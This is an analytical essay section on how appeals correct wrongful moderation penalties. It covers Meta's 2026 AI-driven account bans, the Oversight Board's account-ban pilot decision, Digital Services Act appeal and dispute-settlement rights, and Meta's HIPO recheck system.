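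Appeals help reviewers find wrongful penalties because people who know they followed the rules are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform applies 1,000 penalties, 100 of them wrongly, and 40% of the wrongly penalised users appeal but only 10% of the others do. Of the 130 appeals it receives, 40 (31%) concern mistakes and 90 don't. If reviewers checked 130 penalties at random, they would find about 13 mistakes. A good system for ranking penalties by how likely they are to be wrong might find more than 40, but appeals also bring in mistakes that such a system would miss because the automated enforcement was confident in them.

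The other 60 wrongly penalised users never appeal. Some don't know they can, some can't get into their account or understand the form, and some expect to lose. These obstacles are worse for some groups than for others. Suppose 60% of wrongly penalised users appeal in one language and 20% in another. Even if the appeals procedure is the same for both and reviewers never err, 40 of every 100 mistakes will go uncorrected in the first language and 80 in the second.

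### Removed posts and deleted accounts

How much a late correction can save depends on what the platform took away. The table shows the share of each of three losses that a correction would prevent. It assumes, as before, that a post gets half of its remaining views each day, and that a shop would have sold the same amount every day for a year. The last column uses the average time that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, took to decide a dispute, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

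| What the user stands to lose | Corrected before the penalty | After 2 days | After 65 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of a post | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| A year's sales through an account | 100% | 99% | 82% |
| Family photographs kept in an account | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only human review before enforcement helps much when a post is urgent or an account matters most on one particular day, as No Kings' did. Appeals work better when the loss from a mistake builds up slowly or the platform can undo it completely. They are also safer for suspected intimate images or threats, because the platform can hide the post while its author appeals. Like the right of reply under the European Media Freedom Act, an appeal lets authors explain context that a cross-check reviewer would have to work out alone.

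The photographs in the last row are safe only while the platform keeps them. The Independent reported that Facebook users have 180 days to appeal against a suspension before the company permanently deletes the profile, and a refused appeal can end the matter sooner. Software can therefore suspend an account immediately, but a person should confirm the decision before the platform erases anything. This is a kind of prior review, but it avoids the usual drawback because the account can't post while it waits.

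Even this check would have to depend on an appeal. McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, wrote in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for entirely legitimate reasons. Two billion a year would be about 5.5 million a day, far too many for people to examine. But most owners of fake accounts presumably have little reason to appeal the loss of any one of them.

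### The account bans of 2026

Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts*, wrote that Meta's March 2026 plan for AI enforcement would give AI more power both to judge accounts and to handle appeals. Meta (2026) had described the plan more cautiously, promising that people would keep "a key role" in the most critical decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts. On a companion page, Meta went further and promised that expert teams make the final decision on these appeals.

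Camille Hanson's experience is hard to reconcile with that promise. She and her husband Calvin live in Portugal and teach English to non-native speakers through Facebook and Instagram, where they had nearly a million followers. One night in March, Meta notified her that it had flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, which draws on reporting by the New York Times, adds that Meta never identified the post at fault. Hanson appealed. A week later, Meta rejected the appeal and told her that it would permanently delete all her information and that she couldn't request another review.

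Constantin describes the refusal as automated. If an expert made the final decision, that expert gave Hanson no reason she could respond to. She could not tell whether an expert or an automated system had made the decision.

The argument from reach implies that the Hansons' accounts deserved extra care, yet the Hansons did not get a remedy through the ordinary appeal despite their following. Nobody outside Meta can say whether the accounts were on the cross-check list. Either Meta's criteria missed a large and vulnerable business, or the accounts were listed and the guaranteed check did not prevent the outcome.

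Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts replied that the company's older AI tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised, and that its newer ones make fewer mistakes than people do. These cases are therefore little evidence of how accurate the newer tools are. But the use of older tools explains only the original bans. Appeals exist to correct the mistakes of whatever tool is in use, and a better tool for future decisions doesn't help someone an older one has already banned.

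Users with much smaller followings have had similar trouble. In September, *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human after killing* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Jasmine Ault of Toronto had lost a Facebook account holding 20 years of memories and could reach only AI chatbots. Meta's support assistant typically responds in under five seconds and can explain why a post was removed, what the appeal options are and how an appeal is progressing. That could help people who would otherwise never appeal. But when Meta launched the assistant, it did not list reversing a ban among the things the assistant could do.

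More than 60,000 people have signed People Over Platforms' *Hold Meta Accountable for Wrongful Account Disabling*, a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report, the group also offers account-recovery services, so it has a stake in the issue. The signatures are good evidence that people want human review of appeals, but they don't show how many bans were wrong.

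Making accounts easy to recover also carries a risk. In May 2026, hackers exploited Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. A thief can claim to be a wrongly banned owner, so whoever reviews an appeal has to verify the person's identity as well as decide whether the ban was right.

### What the Oversight Board found

The Oversight Board published its first decision on an account ban on June 4, 2026. It agreed that Meta was right to permanently ban the Instagram user who had posted images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, but it was much more critical of how Meta bans people in general.

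More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission, most of them from users who didn't understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted no such material. Others could not appeal, or received a refusal within moments of applying. People who feel wronged are the most likely to comment, and the Board itself called these reports anecdotal. But the fault they identify doesn't depend on how representative they are, because an appeal that puts the same facts through the same automated process will usually give the same answer.

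The Board wanted users to be able to give written reasons, and to still see Meta's reasons after losing their accounts. It also suggested labels for claiming an exception, such as news reporting or satire. It advised platforms to prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially for violations that can end an account at the first offence, but did not ask for a person to hear every appeal.

If the software decides which appeals are edge cases and sends reviewers only those it scores as uncertain, they will again miss the mistakes it made with high confidence. For immediate permanent bans, the severity of the penalty would be a better basis for choosing appeals than the software's uncertainty. Meta could have a person review every such appeal in which the user has proved their identity and given a reason.

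Milder penalties would also make mistakes less harmful. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Before a permanent ban, it only stops them from broadcasting live, a feature available only to users with more than 1,000 followers. The Board suggested making an account read-only for a set period, so that its owner could still reach old photographs and messages while appealing.

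The case was a pilot, and the Board offered these as principles without making formal recommendations. Users can ask the Board to review the removal of a single post, but it still has no authority to hear their appeals over the loss of an entire account, even one with thousands of posts.

Outsiders also cannot easily measure the problem. The Board had earlier asked Meta for the number of account restrictions, with reasons, broken down by region and country. Meta now considers that request complete because it publishes such figures for European Union member states, but those figures would not include Ault's ban.

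### A right to appeal in Europe

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives EU users a legal right to complain to a platform about its moderation decisions. Under the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform must give reasons for its answer and decide under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, "not solely on the basis of automated means". This rules out a purely automated refusal, but it is less clear whether each user is entitled to have a person read the complaint. A platform could argue that it complies if software proposes the answers and staff supervise the system.

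Meta may not be meeting even the basic requirements. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that their appeals did not appear to allow explanations or supporting evidence. The chance for users to provide these is the main advantage of appeals over prior review. Hanson could have explained how her teaching business worked, but only if the form had let her and she had known what she was accused of.

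The best overall figures come from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In about two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

Nearly 50 million decisions changed because somebody complained, but a reversal rate of about 30% does not mean that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong. In the example at the start of this section, 31% of appeals concerned mistakes although only 10% of penalties were wrong. A reversal rate of about 30% could come from an error rate of 2%, if every wrongly penalised user appealed and 5% of the others did, or from an error rate of 30%, if guilty and innocent users were equally likely to appeal. The platforms also judged the appeals themselves, so the reversal rate leaves out any mistakes they failed to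 recognise.

The total also gives an idea of how many reviewers it would take to offer everyone a human appeal. It comes to about 226,000 appeals a day across all the platforms. At five minutes each, they would need about 3,300 reviewers working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays. Appeals would probably increase once users knew that a person would read them, and some cases would take longer than five minutes. Even so, large companies could feasibly hire enough people to review appeals, but not the vastly larger number needed to check every removal in advance.

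### Taking the dispute outside the platform

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that an EU country has certified. According to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a page by the Czech telecommunications regulator (CTU), the body must decide within 90 days, or 180 in complex cases, and the user pays nothing or a nominal fee. The European Commission says the platform pays all the fees if the user wins. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the decision does not bind them, and the user can still go to court.

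Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform did not supply the disputed content, and the Centre found for the user by default. Counting these defaults as wins would give users a success rate of 88%, but that rate reflects platforms' cooperation more than their accuracy. The table therefore covers only the decisions in which the Centre saw the content.

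| What the user disputed | Decisions | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Suspension of an account | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Refusal to remove a reported post | more than 2,100 | 63% |

The last row covers false negatives, which cross-check could not correct. An appeals system that is also open to people who report posts can deal with both false negatives and false positives.

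Self-selection affects all three percentages. People choose which decisions to dispute, and civil society groups brought many of the cases about reported posts. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or promote accurate reporting brought more than 1,000 of those reviewed cases. These organisations, which know the platforms' rules and can pick strong cases, won 68% of the time.

Platforms determine which disputes the Centre can judge, because it relies on them to supply the content. Users sent it more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, and over 5,000 were within its scope. It saw the relevant content in less than 3% of those. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. The 35% figure could be too low if platforms mainly sent cases they expected to win, or too high if they sent whichever were easiest to find, so it isn't a sound basis for estimating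 how many bans are wrong.

Winning a dispute often doesn't change how the platform treats the content. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, examines reports from five of these bodies. User Rights, the Berlin body where Eder and Russo work, found that Meta ultimately treated the content as the body advised in about 13% of cases, compared with almost 90% for TikTok. Users got what they had asked for in fewer than 7% of cases against Meta and 69% of cases against TikTok. The same law applies to both companies, so the difference suggests that much of the weakness lies in how Meta responds and could be fixed without new legislation.

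User Rights sends the complainant's explanation to the platform before judging the case, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform reversed its decision at that stage, which ended the dispute. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Many users seem to need only someone who will read their explanation and has the power to act on it.

The Hansons live in the EU and could presumably have taken their dispute to such a body. Appeals Centre Europe has heard disputes about fraud rules since December 2025, but Meta rarely sends it the content of suspended accounts, so they would most likely have won by default and remained banned. The Centre does not take cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so it can't help people whom Meta has falsely accused of the most serious offence. Users must also fill in its forms in one of seven languages, which do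 not include Portuguese.

### Rechecking removals that nobody disputes

A platform can look for its own mistakes without waiting for an appeal. Meta built a system for this called High Impact False Positive Override (HIPO), which the Oversight Board (2022) described in its decision about the Hyderabad newspaper. Software picks out removals that may have been wrong and gives each a priority score. Outside contractors review the highest-scoring posts when they have time, and Meta restores those they find within the rules. Meta can also automatically restore posts that match one reviewers have already cleared, so one review can correct several mistakes.

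HIPO can help people who don't know how to appeal, but its score uses most of the same inputs as the cross-check ranker, including predicted reach and the identity of the user or group that posted. Status can therefore affect whose posts get another review after a removal as well as before it. The newspaper's page had lost its cross-check protection in a general update before Meta removed the post, and nobody reviewed the post through HIPO afterward.

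Predicted reach is a weaker reason for priority at this stage, because a late review can save few of a post's views. By then the more lasting harm is the strike on the author's record, or the loss of the account if that was the last strike allowed. A recheck that gave these harms more weight would leave urgent posts to prior review and focus on harm it can still undo. It would also favour ordinary users more often, since these harms don't depend on audience size.

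### Paying for a person, or finding a reporter

Some users try to reach a person by paying. The Meta Verified subscription promises access to support agents by email or chat at any hour. BGR reported that it costs at least $14.99 a month and that banned Instagram users complained that only subscribers could reach support. A guarantee like this would create a tier of access based on money instead of fame.

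In practice, the subscription seems to be a poor guarantee of help. Some people told the Oversight Board that they had opened new accounts just to buy it and still got no meaningful help. Others said that Meta had disabled their new accounts because banned users may not create them, so even someone banned by mistake can break the rules by opening an account to pay for help.

Paid support is reasonable for advice on how to use an account, because subscribers can fund the extra staff without taking anything from other users. It is much harder to accept for a wrongful ban, because the company would be charging customers to correct its own mistake and would earn more as people became more afraid of being wrongly banned. Article 21 creates the opposite incentive by making the platform pay when the user wins.

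Press attention can succeed where appeals fail. Athenia Rodney has run JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, for 17 years. After hackers took over her accounts, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. Nothing worked until the New York Times intervened, according to Constantin. The journalist with the bullseye over her face had also needed contacts inside Meta, so informal access affects both people who want a post removed and people who want an account back.

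This tier is smaller and less predictable than the cross-check list. A reporter can take up only a few cases and will prefer the most striking ones. Meta may also ban a restored account again. It restored one influencer's account, banned it days later over copyright, and then restored it again. Slashdot quotes a BBC report about a man who appealed his ban for a month. The BBC understood that a human moderator had rechecked his case and upheld the ban, which Instagram later admitted was a mistake. Hours after the BBC asked Meta's press office about him, Meta banned him again.

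A human did review that man's case, and got it wrong. A reviewer who sees only the software's accusation, or has only a few seconds to confirm it, may add little to the original decision. Press enquiries probably succeed partly because someone with authority has to find out what happened and defend the result. Meta could measure how much this matters by investigating 500 randomly chosen refused account appeals each month, each as thoroughly as if a newspaper had asked about it.
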